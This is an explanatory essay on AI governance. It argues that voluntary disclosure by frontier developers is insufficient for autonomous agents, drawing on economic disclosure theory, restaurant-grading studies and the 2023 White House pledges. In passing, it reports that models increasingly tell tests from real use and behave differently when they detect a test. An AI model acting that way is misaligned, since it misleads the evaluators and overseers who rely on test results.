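# Why voluntary disclosure is considered insufficient for governing increasingly autonomous AI systems

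## What voluntary disclosure is and what autonomy changes

In AI governance, voluntary disclosure means a company's release of information about a system's tests, risks or failures when no law requires it. Much of what the public knows about the safety of the leading AI models comes from such disclosure. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, mostly choose for themselves which tests to run, which results to publish and which failures to mention. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with nominees from over 30 countries, found in February 2026 that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary. The first legal duties were just starting in the European Union, South Korea and California. Many researchers and officials think this arrangement is too weak for AI systems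 that act for long stretches without anyone watching, while others think the proposed remedies are worse than the problem.

### What companies publish, and under what obligation

Disclosure takes four main forms. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, known risks and safeguards. A safety framework sets out how the developer will assess severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches a risk threshold. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025, and the documents vary considerably in scope and enforceability. An incident report describes a harmful or dangerous event to the public or an authority. In an invited evaluation, the developer lets an outside organisation test its models or review its safety claims, but still decides whom to invite and what to let them see.

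Any of these can be voluntary or required. An incident report reads much the same either way, and the difference is what happens to a company that leaves something out. We can picture a scale of four steps.

The weakest arrangement is the voluntary statement, where a company faces no legal penalty for silence. President Trump's AI accord with the companies, from autumn 2026, is close to this. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that it leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A legal duty to disclose is stronger because it penalises omission or falsehood. California's SB 53 imposes such a duty for safety frameworks and incident reports. A stronger arrangement still adds verification by someone the company does not control, roughly as nuclear inspectors check what states declare about their material. The strictest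 is approval before release, where an authority must accept the evidence before anyone may sell the product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats medical devices this way, and by early 2025 it had authorised over 1,250 that use AI.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six governance arrangements and rates the FDA's "strong" on accountability. It rates frontier developers' voluntary commitments "failing" because self-reporting is the only check on them, however sincere the company. These are one analyst's ratings. The voluntary commitments also cover the most capable systems in the sample, so Rost acknowledges that the comparison cannot separate the effect of weak institutions from that of technology that is hard to oversee.

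*Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) describes American leaders switching between the two ends of the scale, industry self-regulation and strict approval before a product reaches the market. Some current proposals fall in between. In September 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) relayed a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers police themselves under federal supervision. Where such a body would fall on the scale depends on whether a company could decline to join and whether a failed test would stop a release.

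### Agents and autonomy

Unlike a chatbot that only answers, an AI agent pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code runner or an email account. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats. For example, given photos of receipts from a business trip, the agent transcribes each one, works out the amount and category, and files the claim in the employer's system. If the system flags a hotel bill as over the limit, the agent may stop and ask whether to look up the expense policy. Without tools, the same model could read the receipts but not file the claim.

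This changes the consequences of an error. *The Law of Stop* (2026) contrasts a chatbot that misinforms its user by inventing a fact with an agent that acts on the invented fact, for instance by deleting the wrong file because it misremembered the path.

Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person approving or watching each step. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat it as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is and how many things it can do. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised is therefore more autonomous than one that has dozens of tools but asks before using any of them. Their scale has five levels, each named for the role left to the user.

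| Level | The user's role | What the user still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request and carries out nothing without approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and executes |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs a sign-off on a consequential action |
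| 5 | Observer | Reads activity logs and has an emergency off-switch |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels, traces them to a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work and to the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. Many products are already at the upper levels. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agents by Leon Staufer and colleagues, placed browser agents at levels 4 and 5, and agents for business workflows at levels 3 to 5 once deployed.

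Level 4 offers less protection than it seems to. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping", and Anthropic concedes that users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. In traffic from business customers, a human had some part in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. These two figures for human involvement are upper bounds, because the classifier sometimes recorded involvement where there was none.

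In the same data, experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible for software, because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but other kinds of work have no such quick test.

### Forty payments and four thousand

Suppose an assistant drafts 40 supplier payments a day and a clerk approves each one. The clerk knows the suppliers and does not work for the AI's developer. The clerk can catch a wrong account number or a duplicate payment before any money moves, and the refusal goes into the firm's own records. After a few months, the clerk has a fair idea of how often the assistant makes mistakes. If the developer advertises one error in ten thousand and the clerk has caught three in a week, the clerk has reason to doubt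 the developer's figure.

Now suppose an agent makes 4,000 payments a day without human review. The clerk took 20 minutes to approve 40 payments, at half a minute each. Approving 4,000 would take more than 33 hours, so the firm cannot simply bring the clerk back. If one payment in 200 is wrong, the clerk saw one bad draft a week, while the agent sends 20 bad payments a day.

A wrong payment by an AI agent may be hard to notice. A supplier who is underpaid will eventually complain, but one who is overpaid may not. The bank records every transfer, but one to the wrong account looks like any other. The only record of why the agent made the payment, if one exists, is in its activity log, which is held by the firm or the company that runs the agent for it. If the same fault hits a thousand firms in one afternoon, each sees only its own losses, and only a supplier they all share could see the pattern.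 *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, raises the same concern that one bad update could cause failures across a financial system. It also notes that an agent with tools for moving cryptocurrency can do immediate and irreversible damage.

The firm could ask the clerk to check a random 40 of the 4,000 payments. The clerk would still find one bad payment a week, enough to estimate the error rate about as well as before, but 99 others would go through. Sampling would therefore show how often errors occur while preventing very few of them. It also happens only if somebody decides to do it, whereas at 40 payments a day the clerk learned the error rate just by doing the job.

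### The argument in steps

With the example in hand, the case against relying on voluntary disclosure runs as follows.

1. The developer holds most of the evidence about how its systems behave.
2. It has commercial and legal reasons to withhold some of that evidence.
3. A person who approves each step is an independent witness, and autonomy removes that witness.
4. Harm can fall on outsiders who never chose the system.
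5. The developer itself may not know what its agents did.
6. So trust in autonomous systems needs a duty to disclose and a check on what companies disclose. Goodwill is not enough.

Bengio and colleagues report that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their systems, and there is little dispute about this. Companies may also withhold what they know, and an often-cited example comes from the oil industry. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, recounts how ExxonMobil's own researchers modelled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. AI companies have reasons to withhold even less serious information, because publishing a failure can put off customers and help a plaintiff, and describing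 a safeguard can help an attacker. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), which examined what vendors report to public agencies that buy AI, notes that voluntary industry disclosures tend to be selective and risk-averse.

The payments example supports most of the third premise. Speed makes matters worse. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a catalogue of risks for auditors, observes that no one can meaningfully oversee each decision of an agent acting at machine speed. But the clerk could only ever witness what appeared on the screen, and a clerk who approves everything unread witnesses nothing, so some of what autonomy removes was already missing.

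The fourth premise matters because it affects who can press a company to disclose. Under certain conditions, buyers force a seller to disclose by treating silence as bad news. The supplier whose money went astray bought nothing from the AI company, so it has no business to withdraw. Bommasani and colleagues argue more broadly that once companies have deployed AI widely, people cannot meaningfully opt out of its effects on society the way they can decline some other risky products.

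The fifth premise is the least familiar, and Anthropic supplies good evidence for it. The company cannot tell whether the financial trades its model orders go through, and it cannot reliably link a business customer's separate requests into one continuous piece of work. Testing before release does not fill this gap. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a system card can be wrong even if everyone who worked on it was honest.

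Only the second premise is about motive. A company with no wish to hide anything would still hold most of the evidence, its customers would still have taken the clerk out of the loop, strangers would still bear some of the harm, and its logs would still have gaps. Such a company would publish what it knows without a statute, so the case for a duty to disclose depends heavily on motive and on the chance that a less candid rival cuts corners. The case for an outside check depends much less on motive, because a well-meaning company can be mistaken about its own agents, and outsiders cannot tell a candid report from a merely confident one. Even a candid company may need a duty to keep records, since it cannot disclose logs that do not exist.

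### Insufficient is a weaker claim than useless

Voluntary disclosure can still be useful. Anthropic had no obligation to collect or publish the figures above on how users stop approving an agent's actions. It says the data "exists because we chose to build the infrastructure to collect it". Anthropic can fairly take credit for that choice, but it also supports the critics' argument, because another company could choose not to collect such data.

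Most prominent critics call voluntary disclosure insufficient. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) calls for binding enforcement or federal oversight to support the industry's own efforts. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, takes a similar position in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026). Beier and MacCarthy go further, arguing that only swift legislation can restore Americans' trust in AI. Bommasani and colleagues, who endorse no particular bill, summarize their position as "trust but verify": transparency is necessary for accountability but often falls short without some means of verification.

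Several researchers who consider voluntary disclosure insufficient are cautious about claiming that a given mandatory regime would do better. *Disclosure or Marketing?* warns that compulsory self-reports may have the same faults as voluntary ones. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that a law requiring disclosure of training data can be easy to comply with and still protect nobody. Verification is also difficult. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that outsiders generally could not confirm that the model a company had tested was the one it was serving to customers. *Position* (2026), a paper on what behavioural tests can establish, argues that governments already presume a verification apparatus that only partly exists, in which case a law could require a check that nobody yet knows how to carry out.

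Defenders of voluntary disclosure argue that compliance costs money and that waiting for approval delays products that would help people. Rules written this early may also target the wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", in which waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed but acting too soon can entrench measures that do not work. Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the matter, argues that requiring human approval of every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety. A mandate may also end up protecting the large companies it was meant to restrain, because they can spread compliance costs over billions in revenue and a start-up cannot, a complaint also made about Europe's privacy law, the GDPR. An essay in City Journal concludes that self-regulation offers the best prospect for sensible measures, while granting that nothing will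 solve every problem AI raises. Someone who holds this view can accept all five premises and still ask for evidence that the regulator a legislature is actually likely to create would do better than voluntary disclosure.

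## The economic theory of voluntary disclosure

An economic result known as unravelling can be used to argue that AI doesn't need a disclosure law. If sellers can prove what they say, buyers will treat silence as bad news, and every seller except the worst then does better by disclosing, so a law that compels disclosure would add nothing. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) applies this argument to a seller and its customers. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) treats it as a general game of persuasion, in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses which facts to show to a decision-maker.

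### How unravelling works

Grossman uses the example of a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it without being caught, because the buyer will count the apples after the sale. If the seller labels the box "at least six", the buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have printed seven and charged more. By the same logic, the buyer should conclude that a box with no label is empty.

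Suppose five AI developers sell agents whose safety is worth 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 to a customer, respectively. Customers pay what they expect the safety to be worth, and every developer can show its test results for free. Customers cannot tell one silent developer from another, so they start by valuing the safety of any silent developer's agent at 60, the average of all five.

| Round | Customers value silence at | Who now discloses | Who stays silent |
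|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 80 and 100 | 20, 40 and 60 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 20 and 40 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| 4 | 20 | No one | 20 |

The developer worth 60 gains nothing by disclosing in the first round. It discloses in the second because the two best developers have left the silent group and lowered its average. The rounds need not happen in real time. Grossman stresses that buyers need no experience with the seller, because they can work out who would profit from silence.

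Grossman deliberately chose a hard case, a single seller whose customers had never dealt with it before and never would again. With many competing sellers, it is fairly obvious that the good ones will disclose their quality to distinguish themselves. Grossman assumed a single seller because buyers know least about new products, and new products often have only one maker. Even this monopolist cannot profit from withholding information. Grossman concluded that where disclosure costs nothing, a law requiring it has no benefit and may do harm. Buyers who suffer a loss will sue over some fact the seller left out, so sellers will protect themselves by disclosing everything, which will make the important facts hard to find.

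This still does not justify leaving companies entirely alone. Grossman assumes that sellers tell the truth, and asks what a disclosure law would add to a law against lying. Under that assumption, a developer may keep quiet about a failed test but may not report it as a pass. Grossman also concedes that the theorem fails when disclosure is costly, and tells readers to view the policy conclusion "with extreme caution".

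### Where unravelling stops

The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia analysed costly disclosure in 1983. Suppose disclosing costs each of the five developers 15, through staff time or the help that published results give its rivals. The developers worth 80 and 100 still disclose in the first round, because they net 65 and 85, compared with 60 for staying silent. In the second round, the developer worth 60 discloses because it nets 45 rather than 40. The developer worth 40 then stays silent, because it would net only 25 by disclosing and gets 30 by staying silent. Customers cannot tell the two silent developers apart, so they pay 30 for either.

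When developers must pay to disclose, how much disclosure happens can depend on how suspicious the audience already is, unlike in the earlier case. If customers had assumed the worst from the beginning and valued a silent developer at 20, the developer worth 40 would have paid the 15 to disclose and ended up with 25.

Two years later Ronald Dye, another accounting scholar, considered sellers who may have nothing to disclose. Suppose five of ten developers have no test results, for innocent reasons, and are worth 60 on average. The other five have results, one at each of the values above, and can disclose them for free. Those worth 60, 80 and 100 disclose. The two worth 20 and 40 stay silent, along with the five that have no results. These seven are worth 360 divided by 7 on average, or about 51.4, so neither of the two with results has any reason to disclose.

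Customers would not fix this by being more suspicious, because the 51.4 they pay is already right on average. The developer worth 20 gets 31 more than it is worth and the one worth 40 gets 11 more, while the five developers with no results each get nearly 9 less. The developer worth 20 can hide among developers with no results however few there are, and the one worth 40 can do so once they make up more than one in six of all developers.

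So far we have assumed that results are missing by accident, but a developer can also choose not to test. Suppose it can test in secret and hide a bad result. It would then receive 51.4 if the result is 20 or 40, and the full value if the result is 60, 80 or 100, for an average of 68.6. A developer that doesn't test receives 51.4, so testing is worth about 17, but only because the developer can hide a bad result.

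Now suppose a law requires developers to publish every test they run but doesn't require them to run any. Silence would then mean that a system is untested, and an untested system is worth 60. Testing and publishing would also bring in 60 on average, so any cost of testing would be a reason to skip it. A duty to publish without a duty to test could therefore leave the public with less evidence than before. The example exaggerates the incentive to skip testing, since developers also test to find and fix faults, but a legislature would still have to allow for it.

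Milgrom also pointed out that full disclosure requires the buyer to be able to check the statement "I have reported everything I know" as well as the facts in the report. In one version of his game, the buyer can absorb only a limited number of facts, so the seller shows the most favourable ones. A sensible buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown. If a developer ran 200 tests and its system card features ten, the reader should assume that the other 190 went no better than the least impressive of the ten. The reader is not fooled, but does not learn whether the 190 went slightly worse or disastrously.

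### Salad dressing, restaurants and a laboratory

Economists have tested these ideas in consumer markets. Salad dressing is a good test case because nutrition labels are cheap and false ones are easy to expose. American producers could choose whether to label their dressings until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act required labels on most foods. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) compared labels and supermarket scanner data from before and after the change. When labeling was voluntary, every low-fat dressing had a label, but most higher-fat dressings did not.

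In this market, unravelling stopped partway. The unlabelled dressings still varied widely in fat, so a shopper who correctly took a missing label as a bad sign could not tell a fairly fatty dressing from a very fatty one. Once the law required labels, sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly, so some shoppers had evidently not known how much fat they contained. If AI follows the same pattern, voluntary disclosure will identify the best developers fairly well but will do least to distinguish among the worst, which are the ones a regulator most wants to know about.

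Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County allowed a direct comparison of mandatory and voluntary disclosure. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and within a month the county had voted to introduce the grades. From January 1998, inspectors gave each restaurant they visited a card showing an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 or a C for 70 to 79. Each city within the county could decide whether to make restaurants display the card. Restaurants in cities that had not yet required this received the same inspection and card but could choose whether to display it. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998 and combined inspection scores with tax records and hospital admissions.

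| Estimated effect of the grade cards | Display required | Display optional |
|---|---|---|
| Average inspection score | +4.40 points | +3.25 points |
| Revenue of A-grade restaurants | +5.7% | +3.3% |
| Hospital admissions for food-borne illness | −20% | −13% |

Voluntary disclosure achieved about three quarters of the improvement in scores, but Jin and Leslie do not interpret this as a success for voluntary disclosure. Restaurants in areas where disclosure was optional may have cleaned up because they expected their own city to make disclosure mandatory soon, as most did within the year. The threat of regulation may therefore have produced some of the apparent effect of voluntary disclosure.

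The revenue figures illustrate Dye's problem. Where display was compulsory, a B grade raised a restaurant's revenue by only 0.7%, much less than an A did. Where display was optional, the grades made no statistically detectable difference to revenue. Jin and Leslie suggest that the press had stressed the requirement without explaining that it did not apply everywhere, so diners assumed that a restaurant with no card had not yet been inspected. A restaurant with a B could therefore withhold its card and be taken for one of these.

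The hospital figures are much weaker evidence than the other two rows. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the 20% fall does not hold with better data and methods. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California in the years before grading began, so illness was bound to drop afterwards. Ho and colleagues found the same apparent effect in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply with the same title, but reported that the decline is clear only in comparison with central and northern California and is statistically insignificant against the rest of Southern California. A regional outbreak would produce that pattern, so it is safer to say that grading changed what inspectors recorded and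 where people ate, and that nobody has shown how much illness it prevented.

Even the inspection scores should be interpreted with care. After the grade cards were introduced, scores clustered at exactly 90, the lowest score that earned an A. Jin and Leslie think the most likely reason is that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant would otherwise have scored 89. These inspectors were public officials with no stake in the restaurant. An evaluator who depends on an AI developer for access or future work would have more reason to be lenient when a result falls just short of a threshold.

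The comparison between restaurants and AI developers is also limited because only the display of the card was ever voluntary. A public inspector visited every kitchen, applied the same point system and issued a card in a standard format. Most AI developers choose their own tests and report the results in their own way. The Los Angeles results therefore apply to a world where AI inspection is already compulsory and the open question is whether companies must post their grades.

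Silence is also harder to interpret than the theory assumes. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which one player could show or withhold private information and another had to act without knowing what had been withheld. The informed players did roughly what the theory predicts, showing favourable information and withholding unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, at least until they had repeated feedback on their guesses. The informed players' stated beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average, and those who withheld more were acting on those beliefs.

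Unravelling requires customers to follow the reasoning through to the end. If they stop at the first round, they keep valuing silence at 60, and the two of the five developers worth 20 and 40 never have to disclose anything. If they reason one step further, they value silence at 40, which is still more than the worst developer is worth.

Outsiders can also be wrong to assume the worst about a firm that doesn't disclose. *Incomplete Disclosure*, a study of a voluntary restaurant grading scheme, found that some of the best A-grade restaurants did not display their grades, while weaker As and stronger Bs did. Its explanation is that a restaurant with an excellent reputation can show confidence by not displaying its grade. A well-known AI developer might stay quiet for the same reason, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether it was confident or hiding something.

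### The conditions applied to autonomous AI

Unravelling works with AI agents only if customers can check a developer's claims and disclosure is cheap. The audience must also know that the evidence exists, understand it, and be able to punish a developer whose evidence is bad or missing.

Some claims about agents are as easy to check as the number of apples in a labelled box. For example, a customer can confirm that an agent asks before it deletes a file. The claim "our agent is safe" is closer to Grossman's example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which no one can verify because "best" is too vague. A developer can also update a model after testing it, whereas the apples stay the same after the seller labels the box. Some models also behave differently when they detect signs of a test.

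Grossman proposed warranties as a solution when buyers cannot verify quality in advance. Suppose each wrong payment by the agent that makes 4,000 supplier payments a day costs the customer $50 to correct. A developer that promised to reimburse this cost in full would owe $20 a day if its agent erred once in 10,000 payments, but $1,000 a day if it erred once in 200. The careful developer can afford the promise, and customers can reasonably distrust a developer that refuses to make it.

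Warranties seem a promising substitute for disclosure when errors are routine, but they rest on conditions that autonomy weakens. Someone has to notice the failure, and a supplier that an agent has overpaid may not report it. The customer must not be able to affect how often failures happen, yet customers decide how closely to watch their agents. Grossman also assumes that the seller can average its losses over many separate sales. If one faulty update hits a thousand firms at once, the developer may not have the money to refund them all. Even in 1981, Grossman was surprised that warranties were not more common, and noted that people could not buy theft insurance from their burglar alarm companies.

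A developer that already has the results can publish them for very little. The larger costs come from how others use them, for instance in a lawsuit or an attack on the safeguards. Verrecchia's example used the same cost of 15 for every developer, but a plaintiff has little use for a good result, so legal costs fall mainly on developers with bad ones. We should therefore expect developers with good results to keep disclosing and those with bad results to have even more reason to stay silent, much as with salad dressing. Security costs differ because a careful developer may have the most detailed safeguards to protect, so its silence could be innocent.

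Autonomy most weakens the audience's knowledge of what evidence exists. Diners in Los Angeles could have learned that inspectors visited every restaurant, but outsiders have no list of the tests an AI developer ran. The developer's own records of what its agents did may also have gaps, as Anthropic's do. A less candid company could claim such gaps whether or not they existed, which would give it the kind of cover for withholding evidence that Dye described. A duty to keep logs would remove this excuse even if publication stayed voluntary, because everyone would know the evidence existed.

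Customers may also not know what to ask for. Grossman grants in a footnote that a disclosure law appears most useful when a product can go wrong in so many ways that the buyer doesn't know what to ask the seller, and gives the hidden defects of a house as an example. An AI agent with access to email and a bank account can likewise go wrong in more ways than a buyer would know to ask about.

How well people understand a disclosure depends partly on its form. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on the site cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the rest. A plain alert on the pages of the worst restaurants cut them by a further 9%, although the underlying facts were the same. System cards are far harder to read than a hygiene score. A bank that buys AI agents can hire someone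 to read the cards, so large business customers may be closer than diners to the rational buyers in the theory. These customers also get regular feedback on small, frequent errors, the kind of feedback that taught the laboratory players to distrust silence, but they don't get it on rare, severe failures.

Punishment for hiding results is the condition most often missing. Customers can leave a developer that hides its results, which gives a company with a brand to protect some reason to disclose them. Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants an incentive to stay clean, but that franchised branches tended to free-ride on the chain's reputation. Hygiene still improved significantly when grade cards were introduced, so reputation alone had not been enough to bring about that improvement. Companies that build agents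 on another developer's model may resemble those franchises, since they can benefit from the developer's reputation without sharing its standards.

People who are not customers have no business to withdraw from a developer that stays silent. Suppose that customers bear only a quarter of the harm from an unsafe agent, and so value the five levels of safety at 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. If every developer stayed silent, customers would value each agent at the average, 15. If disclosure still costs 15, the safest developer would net 10 by disclosing and 15 by staying silent, so all five stay silent. The market produces no information even though every customer is rational, because most of the people who would want it are not paying customers.

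Even if a law required disclosure, customers might not change what they buy. Golan, Kuchler and Krissoff, in *Do Food Labels Make a Difference?*, observe that mandatory food labels are usually better at informing shoppers than at reducing harm to others, such as the environmental effects of growing the food. Similarly, a firm may buy an agent that it knows sometimes misdirects a supplier's money if the supplier bears the loss. If the firm or the developer had to compensate the supplier, the firm would have its own reason to ask for the test results.

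## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

When customers don't press AI companies for safety information, a government can ask the companies to promise to disclose it. The White House has done this twice, under President Biden in 2023 and President Trump in 2026. Both times the companies signed voluntarily and faced no set penalty for breaking their promises. Researchers have checked the 2023 promises, and their results help in judging the 2026 ones.

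### The eight commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House pledges on July 21, 2023. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) grouped their promises under safety, security and trust. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple followed in July 2024.

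| Commitment | What the companies promised |
|---|---|
| 1. Testing | Have staff and outside experts try to make a system misbehave before its release |
| 2. Information sharing | Tell other companies, governments and researchers about risks and about attempts to get around safeguards |
| 3. Model weight security | Protect unreleased weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from hackers and insiders |
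| 4. Third-party reporting | Make it easy for outsiders to find and report flaws, for instance by paying them a bounty |
| 5. Marking AI content | Develop watermarks or similar ways to identify AI-generated sound and images |
| 6. Public reporting | Publish each system's capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses |
| 7. Research on social risks | Study bias, discrimination and threats to privacy |
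| 8. Public benefit | Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change |

Only the sixth commitment is a promise to report to the public. A company could do much of the rest without leaving evidence outsiders could see.

The commitments also left the companies considerable discretion. The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model, so a company behind the frontier could no longer ignore the commitments until it caught up. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not explained how test results would affect the decision to release a model. On a literal reading, a company could find a serious fault, release the model anyway and still have kept its promise to test.

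The Biden administration described the pledges as a bridge to government action. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) states that the companies intended to keep them until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". That autumn, Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed an order that brought back government review of models before release, but on a voluntary basis, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* recounts.

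### Scoring the promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories on what they had published by the end of 2024. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. Two cover third-party reporting and seven cover public reporting. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own documents showed it had met.

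The team had to make 480 decisions, one for each of 30 indicators at 16 companies. It collected blog posts, technical reports, policies and other company documents, and used an AI search tool to look for any it had missed. It ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis, so that each company controlled its own score by choosing what to publish. Two researchers then separately scored each company on every indicator, giving a source and a quotation each time. Where they disagreed, the whole team discussed the case and settled on a score.

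The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 76%, compared with the roughly 50% expected if both had scored at random. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments. For example, the companies promised to work on "protecting children" without defining the phrase. Meta earned the point for its partnerships with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

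The average score was 52% (53% in the first version of the paper). OpenAI scored highest with 83% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77%, Microsoft with 73%, and Amazon and Meta with 67% each. These six companies made up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work. Apple scored lowest with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

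The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged about 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, the scores partly reflect what the companies would have done without any pledge, and the study cannot separate that from the pledge's effect.

Companies scored worst on model weight security, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The body of the paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but 17% fits the other results better. The commitment has three indicators, so the 16 companies could earn 48 points in total. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two points each. If Amazon and Google, the only others to score, earned one each, the total is 8 out of 48, or 17%. No company earned all three points, so those two could have raised the average to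 at most 21%.

Averages like these also mix companies to which a promise hardly applies with companies to which it matters a great deal. The commitment to mark AI-generated content had the highest average, 92%, partly because half of the signatories made no models that generate sound or images and could earn the points without doing anything. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%. The average for weight security, by contrast, was lowered by some companies that scored zero but mostly don't develop models and so have few weights to protect.

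### What a published record can hide

One of the three indicators for weight security is a program to catch employees who might steal a model. A company that runs an excellent program but keeps quiet about it so as not to help thieves would score zero, the same as a company with no program at all. A company that describes a program in detail on its website and then neglects it would score one.

A low score is therefore weak evidence that a company broke its promise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the companies never promised to publish evidence for most of the commitments. A low score for third-party reporting is stronger evidence than one for weight security, and harder to excuse, because a company has an obvious reason to keep its defences secret, while a bounty that nobody has heard of attracts no reports. Eight companies scored zero for third-party reporting, and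 the average was 34%, twice the average for weight security.

High scores should be read with the same caution. OpenAI received full marks for testing, but a year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cited a whistleblower's account in the Washington Post that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week. Wang and colleagues excluded such evidence for the sake of fairness, so it could not lower the score.

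OpenAI also earned both points for third-party reporting, although Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks the companies' safety work, had told Transformer that its bounty program excluded problems with its models. OpenAI may have changed the program before the study's cut-off, or the promise may have been loose enough to allow the exclusion. Stein-Perlman thought even a bounty with many such exclusions "arguably complies".

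The 52% figure could therefore overstate or understate how well companies kept their promises. It is a better measure of how much evidence they gave the public. By that measure the result is poor, because the companies could have raised their scores just by disclosing what they were already doing, at least where secrecy served no purpose.

The pattern also resembles what economic theory predicts. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also serves as advertising. OpenAI, the top scorer, did not earn the point for reporting its models' limitations. Although the companies had promised to publish both capabilities and limitations, they still had reasons to prefer publishing capabilities.

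### Seoul and a late document from Google

In May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them. The companies also promised to be open about how they carried this out, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit.

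Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on March 25, 2025, and soon opened it to all users of its Gemini app. It did not publish a model card, its name for a system card, until about three weeks after the release. Google explained the delay by calling the release "experimental". It said it had already tested the model and would publish the documentation when the model became generally available.

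That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring the commitments and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

The Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing test results, so Google could claim to have kept its word. Critics could reply that a safety document is most useful before the public starts using the model, and that millions of people can use an "experimental" product. No one had the authority to settle the dispute. A law would have to define a release and set a deadline, and a company that missed it could not avoid the consequences by calling the product "experimental".

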